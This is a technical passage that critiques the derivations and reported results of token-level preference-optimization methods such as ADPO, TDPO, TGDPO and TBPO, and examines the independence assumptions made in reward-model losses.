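For the pair above, the DPO loss is 0.154 and the ADPO loss is 0.734. The extra 0.580 penalizes steps whose margins are near zero or have opposite signs. DPO depends only on the total margin, so step margins of 1 and 1 give the same loss, 0.127, as margins of 3 and −1. The ADPO loss is 0.627 for the first pair of margins and 1.362 for the second. For any fixed total, the ADPO loss is lowest when all steps have equal margins, because −log σ is convex.

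This evenness does not follow from the RLHF objective. If a response is worse than its rival because of one wrong digit, the optimal policy would concentrate the margin on that digit, much as DPO's log-ratios did in the summary with planted errors.

### One label counted as many votes

Suppose that a fraction p of labelers prefer y_w to y_l, and that training can set each step margin freely. The expected ADPO loss is then a separate sum for each step, and each step reaches its minimum at

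d_i = logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

With T steps, the best total margin is T · logit(p) for ADPO and logit(p) for DPO. ADPO treats one person's choice as T independent choices that happened to agree, so its best policy favors the preferred response more strongly. When AA is compared with BB, p is 6/7 and logit(p) is log 6 = 1.792. ADPO would give each of the two steps that margin, for a total of 3.584. AA would then be 36 times as likely as BB, compared with 6 times under the RLHF optimum.

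DPO reaches the same total log-ratio when its β is divided by T. More precisely, the ADPO loss at a given β is at least T times the DPO loss at β/T, and the two are equal when all the step margins are equal. For small margins, the difference is approximately (T/8) times the variance of the step margins. ADPO therefore weakens the KL penalty by a factor of T and also discourages uneven margins. Only the second change needs a new loss, since lowering β in DPO achieves the first. TBPO, the method Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present in *TokenRatio*, also copies the response label to every token, but it adds a weight for prefixes that differ.

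Most datasets have only one label for each pair, so p is 1 and neither loss has a finite optimum. The important difference is then how quickly a pair stops influencing training. DPO's shared gradient weight is σ(−Σ d_i), while ADPO gives the tokens at step i the weight σ(−d_i). At the start, both weights are 0.5 and the two methods have the same gradient. Suppose each of 256 steps has reached a margin of 0.05. If β is 1, this is only about a 5% change per token in the relative probabilities. The total margin is 12.8, so DPO's weight has dropped to about 0.000003 and the pair has almost no further effect. ADPO's weight is still about 0.49 at every step. DPO with β divided by 256 would also have a weight of 0.49. Its gradient would be 256 times smaller than ADPO's, but AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, largely cancels constant factors like this.

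### When the steps cannot move freely

The step margins in a real policy are partly constrained, because the probabilities at each prefix must add up to one. This can change which policy minimizes the ADPO loss. In the two-token example, suppose the training data contain all six pairs of different responses equally often, with labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true rewards. DPO then recovers the RLHF optimum exactly, but minimizing the ADPO loss gives a different policy.

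| Response | RLHF and DPO optimum | ADPO optimum |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.600 | 0.489 |
| AB | 0.200 | 0.273 |
| BA | 0.100 | 0.119 |
| BB | 0.100 | 0.119 |

Here ADPO is less confident than DPO. Labelers tend to prefer both AA and AB to the responses that begin with B, mainly because of the first token. ADPO also applies these preferences to the second token, so it pushes up both A and B after a first A. Their probabilities can't both rise, and the conflict lowers the probability of A after a first A from 0.75 to 0.642. AA is therefore 1.8 times as likely as AB, although three quarters of labelers prefer AA and the RLHF optimum makes it three times as likely. The policy scores 0.890 on the RLHF objective, against 0.916 for the optimum.

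The drop in score is small, but no amount of data would remove it. The drop also limits the claim by Oi and colleagues that ADPO preserves the optimal solution of KL-constrained reward maximization. That claim concerns the form of the policy for given prefix rewards, and it does not guarantee that fitting the ADPO loss to labels on whole responses will find those rewards.

A language model with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens is less constrained, because it can raise the probability of a preferred response's tokens by taking it from tokens that appear in neither response. Long responses also rarely share a prefix after they diverge. The calculation with free margins is therefore probably the better guide to real training, although the network's shared weights still make the steps depend on each other.

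### The math experiments

Oi and colleagues trained four open models on GSM8K using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They set β = 1 and used 256 segments for ADPO. They tested the models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Llama-3-8B scored 64.37% on GSM8K after DPO and 68.08% after ADPO. On MATH500, it scored 18.0% after DPO and 21.0% after ADPO. Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-3-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B also scored higher with ADPO than with DPO, by 1.1 to 2.2 points on GSM8K and 1.4 to 1.6 points on MATH500.

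Over three training runs, the standard deviation of these scores was at most 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH500. This measures variation between training runs, but not variation from the choice of test questions. With MATH500's 500 questions and an accuracy near 20%, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about 1.8 points. Llama's three-point gain amounts to 15 questions. All eight scores moved in the same direction, which is more convincing than any single gap.

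Moving the sum outside log σ also raised all eight scores by 0.4 to 3.4 points for cDPO, a variant that singles out critical tokens in incorrect reasoning. ADPO still outperformed DPO at three LoRA ranks and with Llama-3-70B, where it scored 89.23% on GSM8K and DPO scored 88.10%. The comparison without LoRA is harder to interpret because its DPO scores, 64.37% and 18.00%, are identical to the LoRA results, which suggests that the baseline was not retrained. The slowest version of ADPO took only 5.7% longer to train than DPO.

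### Chat, and the number of segments

For chat, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, which the ranking model PairRM had compared. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% before training to 40.3% with DPO and 45.8% with ADPO. SimPO, which scores responses by their average log-probability per token and uses no reference policy, reached 44.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so ADPO is clearly ahead of DPO but not clearly ahead of SimPO. On Arena-Hard, ADPO's win rate was 34.4% and DPO's was 32.6%, with standard errors of 1.4 points.

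The next table gives the results by number of comparisons. The first four columns of scores are accuracies on GSM8K, and the last is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Comparisons per pair | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 64.37 | 77.03 | 86.96 | 67.78 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 64.29 | 76.88 | 87.95 | 68.61 | 41.0 |
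| 128 | 66.72 | 77.63 | 89.16 | 69.83 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 68.08 | 78.32 | 88.10 | 69.98 | 44.6 |
| 512 | 67.32 | 77.94 | 88.02 | 70.36 | 44.7 |
| One per token | 66.41 | 78.09 | 88.48 | 70.36 | 45.8 |

The main chat result uses 128 segments, whereas the main math results use 256. With 256, the chat score is 44.6%, which matches SimPO's. The best number of segments also varies by model, so part of ADPO's advantage over a DPO run with one fixed setting may come from having an extra setting to tune.

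With two segments, two models got slightly worse on GSM8K and two improved by less than a point. If comparing parts of a response were valuable in itself, one might expect two segments to provide some of the benefit. Oi and colleagues suggest that a few large segments produce unnatural splits, but 128 segments work well even though they can also cut a long answer in the middle of a phrase. A simpler explanation, from the repeated-vote calculation, is that two segments weaken the KL penalty by a factor of about two, and 128 segments by a factor of up to 128.

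Finer splits did not help everywhere, either. Windows of four tokens or fewer beat DPO on GSM8K but not always on MATH500, although Oi and colleagues report that they did so consistently. On MATH500, Llama scored 17.4% with four-token windows and 18.0% with DPO, and one comparison per token only tied with DPO for Llama and Gemma.

### Would DPO with a smaller β do as well?

If the repeated votes explain the gains, DPO should match ADPO once its β is small enough. For ADPO with β = 1 and 256 segments, the comparable β for DPO is 1/256, or about 0.004. For short answers with many empty segments, it might be nearer 0.01. The published sweep covers only GSM8K and stops at 0.5. Each cell below gives DPO's accuracy first and ADPO's second.

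| Model | β = 0.5 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.47 / 68.61 | 64.37 / 68.08 | 63.91 / 64.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.71 / 78.85 | 77.03 / 78.32 | 75.82 / 77.48 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.87 / 88.10 | 86.96 / 88.10 | 86.73 / 88.70 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 66.94 / 70.05 | 67.78 / 69.98 | 67.63 / 69.22 |

ADPO outperforms DPO in all twelve comparisons at equal β, but equal β does not mean an equally strong pull towards the reference. The smallest β tried with DPO is still about 50 to 130 times the value that would make the pull comparable. The trend in the table doesn't settle how DPO would perform at lower values, because as β falls from 1.0 to 0.5, DPO improves with Gemma and Qwen but gets worse with Llama and DeepSeek.

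The two tables allow one rough test, because two-segment ADPO at β = 1 should resemble DPO at β = 0.5 apart from the penalty on uneven margins. ADPO scored higher with Llama (64.29 against 62.47) and DeepSeek (68.61 against 66.94), lower with Gemma (76.88 against 77.71) and about the same with Qwen (87.95 against 87.87). The Llama and DeepSeek results suggest an effect beyond the change in β. But none of the gaps exceeds two points, and with only 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

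The training curves fit the repeated-vote account but do not prove it. As Oi and colleagues increased the number of segments, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses moved further apart, as we would expect from a weaker KL penalty. But early in training, the differences between preferred and rejected responses were concentrated in the middle and late parts of the answers, so the penalty on unevenness probably had an effect too.

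Response lengths are another hint that ADPO policies can move far from where they started. Oi and colleagues describe ADPO's outputs as slightly longer than DPO's and suggest that comparing every prefix encourages a model to spell out its reasoning. Consistent with this, Llama's average length on MATH500 rose from 870 to 918. Gemma's rose from 895 to 2,192, while its accuracy rose 1.4 points. An increase that large could also mean that some outputs fail to stop. With cDPO, responses mostly got shorter, and Llama's average on MATH500 fell from 1,860 to 847.

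A DPO run on GSM8K with β between 0.004 and 0.01 would distinguish the two explanations, but no other group appears to have published one, or any other replication of ADPO or reply to it. The closest evidence comes from chat. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary DPO at sixteen combinations of learning rate and β, with β between 0.005 and 0.1. Their best run reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above ADPO's 45.8%. These figures are not directly comparable, because their model started from 28.5% rather than 26.0% and they chose the best run by its score on the same benchmark. Measured from the starting model, their DPO gained 17.9 points, ADPO gained 19.8, and the DPO baseline that ADPO was compared with gained 14.3. Tuning might therefore account for much of ADPO's lead in chat, but these figures can't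 separate the effect of β from that of the learning rate or the training data.

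## Normalizing terms that differ between prefixes

A token-level optimal policy needs a partition function at every prefix because next-token probabilities must sum to one. DPO's derivation avoids computing these functions, either by treating the response as a whole or by summing token terms that telescope. TDPO, TGDPO, ADPO and TBPO set up the token-level problem differently, and their partition functions neither cancel nor telescope. Each method removes them differently, and not all of the removals are valid.

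### Why the terms remain

Let Q(s,a) stand for whatever a method takes token a to be worth at prefix s. The best next-token probabilities are then

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β), summed over all next tokens a.

Taking logs and adding over a whole response gives

Σ Q(s,a) = β Σ log-ratios + β Σ log Z(s).

While two responses share a prefix, the same partition function Z(s) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. After they diverge, each response has its own partition functions.

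Suppose the two-token example gives all its reward at the last token. The partition function is then (6 + 2)/2 = 4 after A and (1 + 1)/2 = 1 after B. AA and AB both pass through A, so the 4 cancels when a labeler compares them. When the labeler compares AA with BA, the partition functions don't cancel and leave log 4 − log 1 = 1.386, most of the true reward difference of 1.792.

These leftover terms cancel if Q includes the correct future value. In the full optimum, the value of a first A includes the value of following the best policy from there on, which is log 4. The first token adds this amount to the sum, and the second token's partition function removes it. Two shortcuts prevent this cancellation. One-step improvement assumes that the reference will write the rest of the response, so it values the continuation after A at the average reward, (1.792 + 0.693)/2 = 1.242. Step-by-step normalization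 counts only the token's own reward, which is zero for a first A here.

| Policy | First token A | AA | AB | BA | BB | Score on the RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.916 |
| One-step improvement on the reference | 0.776 | 0.582 | 0.194 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.915 |
| Step-by-step normalization, reward on the last token | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

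All three policies choose A with probability 0.75 after a first A. They differ only in the first token, where the future matters.

One-step improvement appears to lose almost nothing in this table, but it can do much worse when a start is good only if the right choice follows. Suppose AA is worth 5, AB is worth −5, and both responses that begin with B are worth 1. After an A, the reference picks AA and AB equally often, so one-step improvement values A at 0 and chooses it with probability 0.27. The true optimum chooses A first with probability 0.96, because it would nearly always follow A with another A.

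### TDPO: improving on the reference by one step

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, take the one-step route. Their method, TDPO, draws prefixes from the dataset and, at each one, maximizes

E[A_ref(s,a)] − β · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)), with a sampled from the policy.

The advantage under the reference, A_ref(s,a), is how much better token a is than the reference's average choice at s, if the reference then writes the rest. Two assumptions enter in the optimization problem. The first is that the prefixes are fixed, so the choice of token doesn't affect which prefixes come later. The second is that the reference's advantage can be used to value the future, which the objective would otherwise ignore. Zeng and colleagues prove that a policy whose expected advantage is non-negative at every prefix earns at least as much reward as the reference. Such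 a policy may not be optimal.

The partition functions are different for the two responses, as Zeng and colleagues note, so they can't cancel them as DPO does. They rewrite them instead. The advantage is Q_ref(s,a) minus V_ref(s), the reference's average reward from s onwards, and for the policy that solves the problem above,

β log Z(s) − V_ref(s) = β · KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)).

This is the forward KL divergence, with the reference first and the policy second. It is the exact gap between a log of averaged exponentials and a plain average. Adding up the advantages then gives

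total reward = β Σ log-ratios + β Σ KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)) + V_ref(x).

The last term cancels between two responses to the same prompt. TDPO's margin is therefore the DPO margin plus β times the forward KL summed along the preferred response, minus β times the same sum along the rejected one. For AA against BA, the one-step policy has a DPO margin of 1.648, and the KL terms add 0.144, giving the expected 1.792.

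This derivation is correct for the problem it starts from, but its target is the one-step policy. With unlimited labels that follow the true reward, training with TDPO's loss therefore converges to a probability of 0.582 for AA, whereas training with DPO's converges to 0.600. The extra term moves training away from the optimum of the RLHF objective.

The divergence on the preferred response enters the margin with a positive sign, so training can also lower the loss by moving the policy away from the reference along that response. Zeng and colleagues note this problem, and they preferred stability to faster training. Their second version, TDPO₂, puts a stop-gradient on the preferred response's KL, so the KL stays in the loss but the optimizer treats it as a constant. They also multiply the difference between the two KL sums by a free weight α, usually 0.5. Neither change follows from the derivation,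 which sets the weight at 1 and requires gradients through both sums.

The stop-gradient changes where training ends up. Take a pair on which labelers disagree, and a policy whose predicted preference matches the labels exactly. An ordinary likelihood has zero expected gradient there. For TDPO₂, differentiating the loss leaves a term proportional to α times the gradient of the forward KL on both responses, and this pulls the policy back towards the reference. In the two-token example with α = 0.5 and all six pairs equally common, the expected update is zero at a policy that gives AA a probability of about 0.47. TDPO₂ is better understood as a DPO-like loss with an added forward-KL regularizer than as the maximum-likelihood loss of the theorem behind it. (The code listing in the paper differs again. It never sums over positions before applying log σ, so run as printed it would give every token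 a loss of its own, as ADPO does.)

The changes that don't follow from the theory account for most of the reported gain in accuracy. Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, then measured the entropy of sampled responses and accuracy against the preferred answers.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO₁ (as derived) | 60.08 | 4.727 |
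| TDPO₂ | 67.33 | 4.915 |

The derived loss raised accuracy by 0.65 points, and the modified loss raised it by another 7.25. But most of the gain in diversity, measured by entropy, came from the derived loss. On movie reviews, values of α above 0.5 made the reward harder to optimize, as expected from a stronger pull towards the reference.

### TGDPO: dropping the terms

To give each token its own weight inside the DPO loss, taken from an existing token-level reward, *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first bounds the RLHF objective from above by a sum of separate problems, one for each step. The bound is loose. In the example with all reward on the last token, it equals 1.386, while the true maximum is 0.916, because the second-step problem can be solved with A as the first token without counting the KL penalty for choosing it.

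Each of these problems still depends on the policy because its prefixes are sampled from it, so Zhu and colleagues relax the problem by taking prefixes from the data instead. They cite TDPO for this step, but TDPO scores a token by its advantage, which includes expected later rewards, while TGDPO uses only the token's own reward. When all token weights equal one, the solution is the step-by-step policy from the table, which gives AA a probability of 0.375.

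The probability of a preference is then σ(φ + δ), where φ is the weighted difference between the two responses' log-ratios and δ is the weighted difference between their log partition functions. Nobody can compute δ, but it doesn't depend on the policy being trained. Zhu and colleagues drop δ from the loss, arguing that because σ is strictly increasing, σ(φ + δ) and σ(φ) have the same maxima and directions of ascent.

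With one comparison and one label, training increases φ without limit whether or not the normalizing terms are kept, and δ affects only the speed. With δ = log 4, the gradient weight at the start of training is 0.2 rather than 0.5. But a loss over a dataset sums many comparisons that share one policy, and each has its own δ. Dropping the terms therefore changes the comparisons' relative gradient weights, and with them the direction of the total gradient. It also changes the minimum whenever labels for a pair disagree. Labelers prefer AA to BA with probability 6/7, so the best value of φ + δ is log 6. The best φ is then log 6 − log 4 = 0.405 if δ is kept, and log 6 = 1.792 if it is dropped.

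The same reasoning would remove terms that matter. The reference log-probabilities in the DPO loss don't depend on the policy being trained either, so by this argument one could delete them and train without a reference. Zhu and colleagues do something close to this in an appendix, where they recover SimPO from their framework by replacing a difference of reference log-probabilities with SimPO's constant target margin, on the grounds that constants don't move the maximum. They add the length term of R-DPO, a variant meant to stop models from exploiting length, in the same way. If constants made no difference, there would be no reason to include either term, or to tune SimPO's margin between 0.5 and 3.0 as Zhu and colleagues did for their baselines.

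When all the weights are one, dropping δ is still invalid, but it leaves the ordinary DPO loss. With enough labels, minimizing that loss gives 0.600 for AA instead of the 0.375 that is optimal according to the derivation. Ignoring the future and dropping the partition functions are errors of the same size in opposite directions, so they cancel. When the weights differ between tokens, the errors no longer cancel exactly.

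In practice, Zhu and colleagues first train a DPO model and use β times its log-ratio for each token as that token's reward, r. The token's weight is 1 + αr in a preferred response and 1 − αr in a rejected one. This α is a different constant from TDPO's. In the example, with α = 0.5, a first A would have a weight of about 1.24 in a preferred response and 0.76 in a rejected one. The score of a response therefore depends on whether the labeler chose it, which is impossible in a Bradley–Terry model with a single reward function.

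Weighting tokens may still be a good idea. TGDPO beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard across four training set-ups. When Zhu and colleagues trained both methods until their losses converged, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 41.7% to 30.7%, almost back to the starting model's 30.6%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. These results support the two-stage recipe as a useful heuristic, but they would be the same whether or not the elimination argument held.

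Their comparison with TDPO is less informative than it appears, because they ran TDPO with a KL weight of 0.01, one fiftieth of the value Zeng and colleagues used. At that weight, the TDPO and DPO losses are nearly the same. They report that the two methods performed very similarly, with 40.7% for TDPO and 41.7% for DPO in the same set-up.

### ADPO: absorbing the terms into the reward

ADPO removes the partition function by redefining the reward. In an appendix, Oi and colleagues subtract β log Z(s) from the reward of every token that follows s. They call the redefined reward equivalent to the original because the shift depends only on the prefix.

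The two rewards are equivalent for choosing the next token at a fixed prefix, but they differ when comparing across prefixes. Potential-based shaping telescopes over a response, whereas ADPO's shift subtracts a term at each prefix and never adds it back. With the reward on the last token, the totals in the example change as follows.

| Response | Original reward | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.792 | 0.405 |
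| AB | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0 |

Labelers prefer AB to BA two times out of three, but the shifted rewards imply that they prefer BA at that rate. The shift reverses ADPO's own comparison at the second position in the same way, so ADPO's prefix-wise preference model doesn't make the shift harmless.

This bears on the claim that ADPO leaves the solution of KL-constrained reward maximization unchanged. To prove it, Oi and colleagues show that the prefix rewards sum to the reward of the whole response, and conclude that the resulting distribution is the RLHF optimum. That conclusion holds if one normalizes once over all complete responses. But the model in ADPO's loss normalizes at every prefix, which divides each response's weight by the product of the partition functions along its path. The two distributions agree only if that product is the same for every response. With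 the reward on the last token, the product is 4 for responses that begin with A and 1 for the others, so AA has a probability of 0.6 when normalizing once and 0.375 when normalizing at every prefix.

A suitable decomposition recovers 0.6. One assigns log 4 = 1.386 to a first A, 0.405 to a second A after it, −0.693 to a B after it, and zero to every other token. The totals still match the original rewards, but the partition functions are now 2.5 at the prompt and 1 after either first token. Normalizing step by step gives AA a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. An unsuitable decomposition can be arbitrarily bad. If a first A gets −10 and the token after it gets the full original reward plus 10, the totals still match, but the probability of AA drops to about 0.00003.

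Oi and colleagues prove that every reward has an additive decomposition, but any decomposition satisfies their proof, even a bad one. The right one includes the value of each prefix in the reward of the token that leads there, and training would have to discover those values. Their related theorem, that the log-ratios of a token-by-token policy can represent any reward, follows more simply from DPO's original result. That result already provides a policy whose log-ratio matches the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and the chain rule splits this log-ratio into tokens.

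### TBPO: keeping the terms and estimating them

TBPO, which Nguyen and colleagues published in May 2026, compares tokens position by position, as ADPO does, but leaves the partition functions in the loss. Its first variant, TBPO-Q, scores a token by the reward the reference would go on to earn after it. The margin for one step becomes

d + β log Z(prefix of y_w) − β log Z(prefix of y_l),

where d is the step margin that ADPO would use. Nguyen and colleagues write the correction as a state weight, the rejected prefix's partition function divided by the preferred one's. It equals 1/4 at the second token when AA beats BA. If the preferred response was already ahead, the weight stops training from crediting the whole of that lead to the next token.

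In the example, this removes the conflict that lowers ADPO's probability of a second A after a first A from 0.75 to 0.642. With the exact partition functions, log 4 accounts for the advantage of having started with A, so a probability of 0.75 fits every comparison at the second token. The probability of AA rises from 0.489 under ADPO to 0.571.

That is still below the one-step policy's 0.582. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this policy minimizes their loss, but their proof assumes that preferences follow the token-level model, in which the probability for a response is a product over its steps. For AA against BA, the model requires the first token to win with probability 0.776 and the second with 0.857, but the data contain only one label for the pair. The loss has the same target as TDPO, so even if the assumption held, the result would be the best single step from the reference, not the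 RLHF optimum.

To estimate log Z, TBPO-Q attaches a small network to the language model's last hidden layer and trains it alongside the policy, blocking its gradients from the language model. Nguyen and colleagues don't describe a separate training target for the network, so it presumably learns from the preference loss. With many labels for each prefix, that loss would be enough to determine log Z. But if each pair has only one label and prefixes rarely recur, the network could also lower the loss by predicting which response is better, leaving the policy less to learn.

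The second variant, TBPO-A, scores tokens by their advantage under the reference policy. The partition functions become forward KL divergences, as in TDPO. TBPO-A estimates these divergences from single tokens, using the current policy in place of the optimal one.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback and averaged their scores over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The baselines include BPO, which applies TBPO's family of losses to whole responses.

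| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.82 | 55.59 |
| DPO | 66.24 | 59.30 |
| BPO | 65.72 | 58.29 |
| TIS-DPO | 66.82 | 59.66 |
| TDPO | 67.91 | 58.41 |
| TBPO, state weight fixed at 1 | 68.37 | not reported |
| TBPO-Q | 70.38 | 60.95 |
| TBPO-A | 70.50 | 60.73 |

TBPO scored highest on both models. TDPO beat DPO by 1.7 points on Llama but lost to it by 0.9 on Mistral, mostly because of a six-point drop on grade-school math. The baselines do not include ADPO or TGDPO.

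Fixing the state weight at 1 amounts to ignoring the partition functions, and is the most direct published test of whether they matter. On Llama, this reduces TBPO-A's 4.26-point lead over DPO by 2.1 points, or about half. The benchmarks' standard errors imply an error of about half a point for each average, so the drop is probably not due only to chance in the choice of test questions. But those errors don't include variation between training runs, and there is no such test on Mistral, where the lead over DPO is only 1.65 points.

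The half that remains could come from at least two sources, because TBPO changes the shape of the loss as well as its granularity. With the settings Nguyen and colleagues used, the loss for each token is (exp(−d) − d − 1)/4, where d now includes the state weight. The gradient weight is 0.5 when d is zero, the same as DPO's before multiplying by β. But as the margin grows, it falls only to 0.25, whereas DPO's falls to zero. With a single label per pair, every token therefore keeps pushing the policy in the same direction throughout training, which should make wrong labels more harmful. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of the pairs, TBPO-A's score fell from 70.50 to 67.63, a larger drop than from removing the state weight. They didn't retrain the baselines on the noisy data, so we don't know whether DPO's score would have fallen less.

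The two variants estimate different corrections, so their near tie is harder to explain than Nguyen and colleagues suggest when they attribute it to a shared correction. TBPO-Q's correction belongs to a model that scores tokens by total future reward, and TBPO-A's to a model that first subtracts the value of the prefix. For the second token of AA against BA, the exact weight is 0.25 for TBPO-Q and 0.87 for TBPO-A, which is much closer to 1, or no correction. If the partition functions were responsible for the gain, one would expect TBPO-A to perform more like the version with the weight fixed at 1, but it matched TBPO-Q. Comparing the trained network's output with exact values of log Z, on a problem small enough to compute them, would show whether TBPO-Q's weight provides the correction derived for it.

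## Independence assumptions in reward models

The token-level losses described so far all start from one label per pair of responses. Real preference data have more structure. One labeler may rank several responses, different people label different prompts, some responses are near copies of each other, and developers usually want responses to have more than one quality. The usual reward-model loss still treats every comparison as an independent draw from a single Bradley–Terry model. DPO uses the same likelihood, so most of the consequences apply to it too.

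### Rankings split into pairs

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time picking a response with probability proportional to exp(reward). If r₁ is the reward of the top-ranked response and r_K that of the last,

P(ranking) = Π exp(r_j) / [exp(r_j) + … + exp(r_K)], multiplied over j = 1 to K − 1.

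The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of K responses as K − 1 successive choices of the best remaining response. With K = 2, it is the Bradley–Terry model. InstructGPT's loss instead multiplies the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

The two likelihoods differ even on the two-token example. Plackett–Luce gives the ranking AA, AB, BA a probability of 6/9 × 2/3 = 0.444. The three pairwise probabilities multiply to 0.75 × 0.857 × 0.667 = 0.429. Excluding the circular outcomes, which have a total probability of 1/7, raises the product to 0.5, so the two likelihoods still differ.

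Fitting the wrong likelihood nevertheless gives the right rewards. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this for rewards that are linear in known features. If rankings follow Plackett–Luce, the full likelihood and the split version both converge to the true reward, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rankings. The split works because, under Plackett–Luce, the chance that one response outranks another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, whatever else is in the list. AA outranks AB with probability 0.75 whether or not BA is there. Each pair's term is therefore lowest on average at the true rewards, and so is their sum, however correlated the pairs are. (ADPO, which also counts one label many times, has no such protection.)

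Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also show that, with many rankings, the full likelihood gives an estimate with smaller variance than the version that splits each ranking into pairs. In their simulations, with random three-dimensional features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood also had smaller error, and the gap was wider at K = 9 than at K = 4. The variances are easy to calculate when all K responses are equally good.

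| Responses ranked | Choices in the ranking | Pairs after splitting | Precision of the split estimate relative to the full likelihood | Information the split loss implies, relative to what it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 94% | 1.7 times |
| 9 | 8 | 36 | 88% | 3.3 times |

So splitting 100 rankings of nine responses gives about the same precision as using the full likelihood on 88, which is a modest reduction. The last column shows that the split loss also greatly overstates certainty, which is a more serious problem for anyone who computes confidence intervals from the curvature of the loss or balances the loss against a regularizer.

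Neither effect explains the overfitting that InstructGPT's developers saw when they shuffled the pairs. After shuffling, each response appears in K − 1 separate comparisons, so with K = 9 the network may update on the same text eight times in one pass. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model tends to overfit after a single epoch, and that repeating data within an epoch has the same effect. When all the pairs from a prompt are in one batch element, each response contributes to a single update. Grouping the pairs changes the order and size of the gradient steps but not the total loss, so it prevents memorization without changing the independence assumption. The theory of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao doesn't cover this problem because it assumes fixed features and an exact minimum.

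InstructGPT's loss also divides by each prompt's number of pairs. Lambert points out that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate. After the division, a ranking of nine responses counts as much as a ranking of four, although it contains more than twice as many choices. Such weights affect only precision if the model of the labels is correct, but they change which reward training converges to if it is wrong.

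Plackett–Luce also assumes independence. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes that, under this model, pairs in a ranking that share no response are independent, so one ranking of K responses supplies K/2 independent comparisons (rounded down). The paper also argues that people probably don't behave this way, since a single evaluator would be unlikely to rank each copy afresh if a list contained several copies of the same two items. The split loss is safer here because it needs only the pairwise probabilities to be right.

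### Labels pooled over people

A reward model usually has no input for who gave a label. Suppose each person u has a reward r_u and labels according to Bradley–Terry. The chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then the average of σ(difference in reward) over people, whereas the loss fits σ of one shared difference. For that shared difference to be the average reward difference, this would have to hold:

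E_u[σ(r_u(y₁) − r_u(y₂))] = σ(E_u[r_u(y₁) − r_u(y₂)]).

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO's derivation must replace the average of σ across people with σ of their average reward difference to reach the policy that maximizes average reward. Since σ is not linear, this replacement is only an approximation, and it can get the sign wrong. Suppose 60% of people have a reward difference of +2 in favor of y₁, and 40% have a difference of −4. The average difference is −0.4, which favors y₂, but the average of σ is about 0.54, which favors y₁.

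| Order of operations | Probability of preferring y₁ | Implied reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average the rewards, then apply σ | 0.401 | −0.4 |
| Apply σ for each person, then average | 0.536 | +0.143 |

The average reward is higher for y₂, but a reward model trained on the pooled labels gives y₁ the higher reward. With a uniform reference and β = 1, a policy trained with this model would make y₁ 1.15 times as likely as y₂, whereas one trained on the average reward would make it 0.67 times as likely. The labels barely reflect how strongly the minority prefers y₂, because people with a reward difference of −4 already choose y₂ 98% of the time. If their difference were −8, the average difference would drop to −2, but the pooled probability of choosing y₁ would fall only from 0.536 to 0.529.

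A better loss can't fix this as long as the labels are anonymous. A population in which everyone has a difference of +0.143 would produce the same data. Shirali and colleagues prove the general result that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. A population in which everyone has a difference of +2 but 45% of the labels are accidentally reversed would also fit, so a method that treats disagreement as error could "correct" labels that reflect a minority's real preferences. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), for example, drops the usual assumption that label errors are independent of content and estimates each pair's error rate from features such as response length.

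Whether the average reward is the right target is debatable. Under Bradley–Terry, a larger difference between a person's rewards for two options means they choose between them more consistently, so averaging gives consistent people more influence, as if they cared more. Shirali and colleagues prefer the average because only weighted sums of people's rewards give the same ranking for all rewards consistent with the preference data, and equal weights treat people equally. They also call the choice of target a social and policy question.

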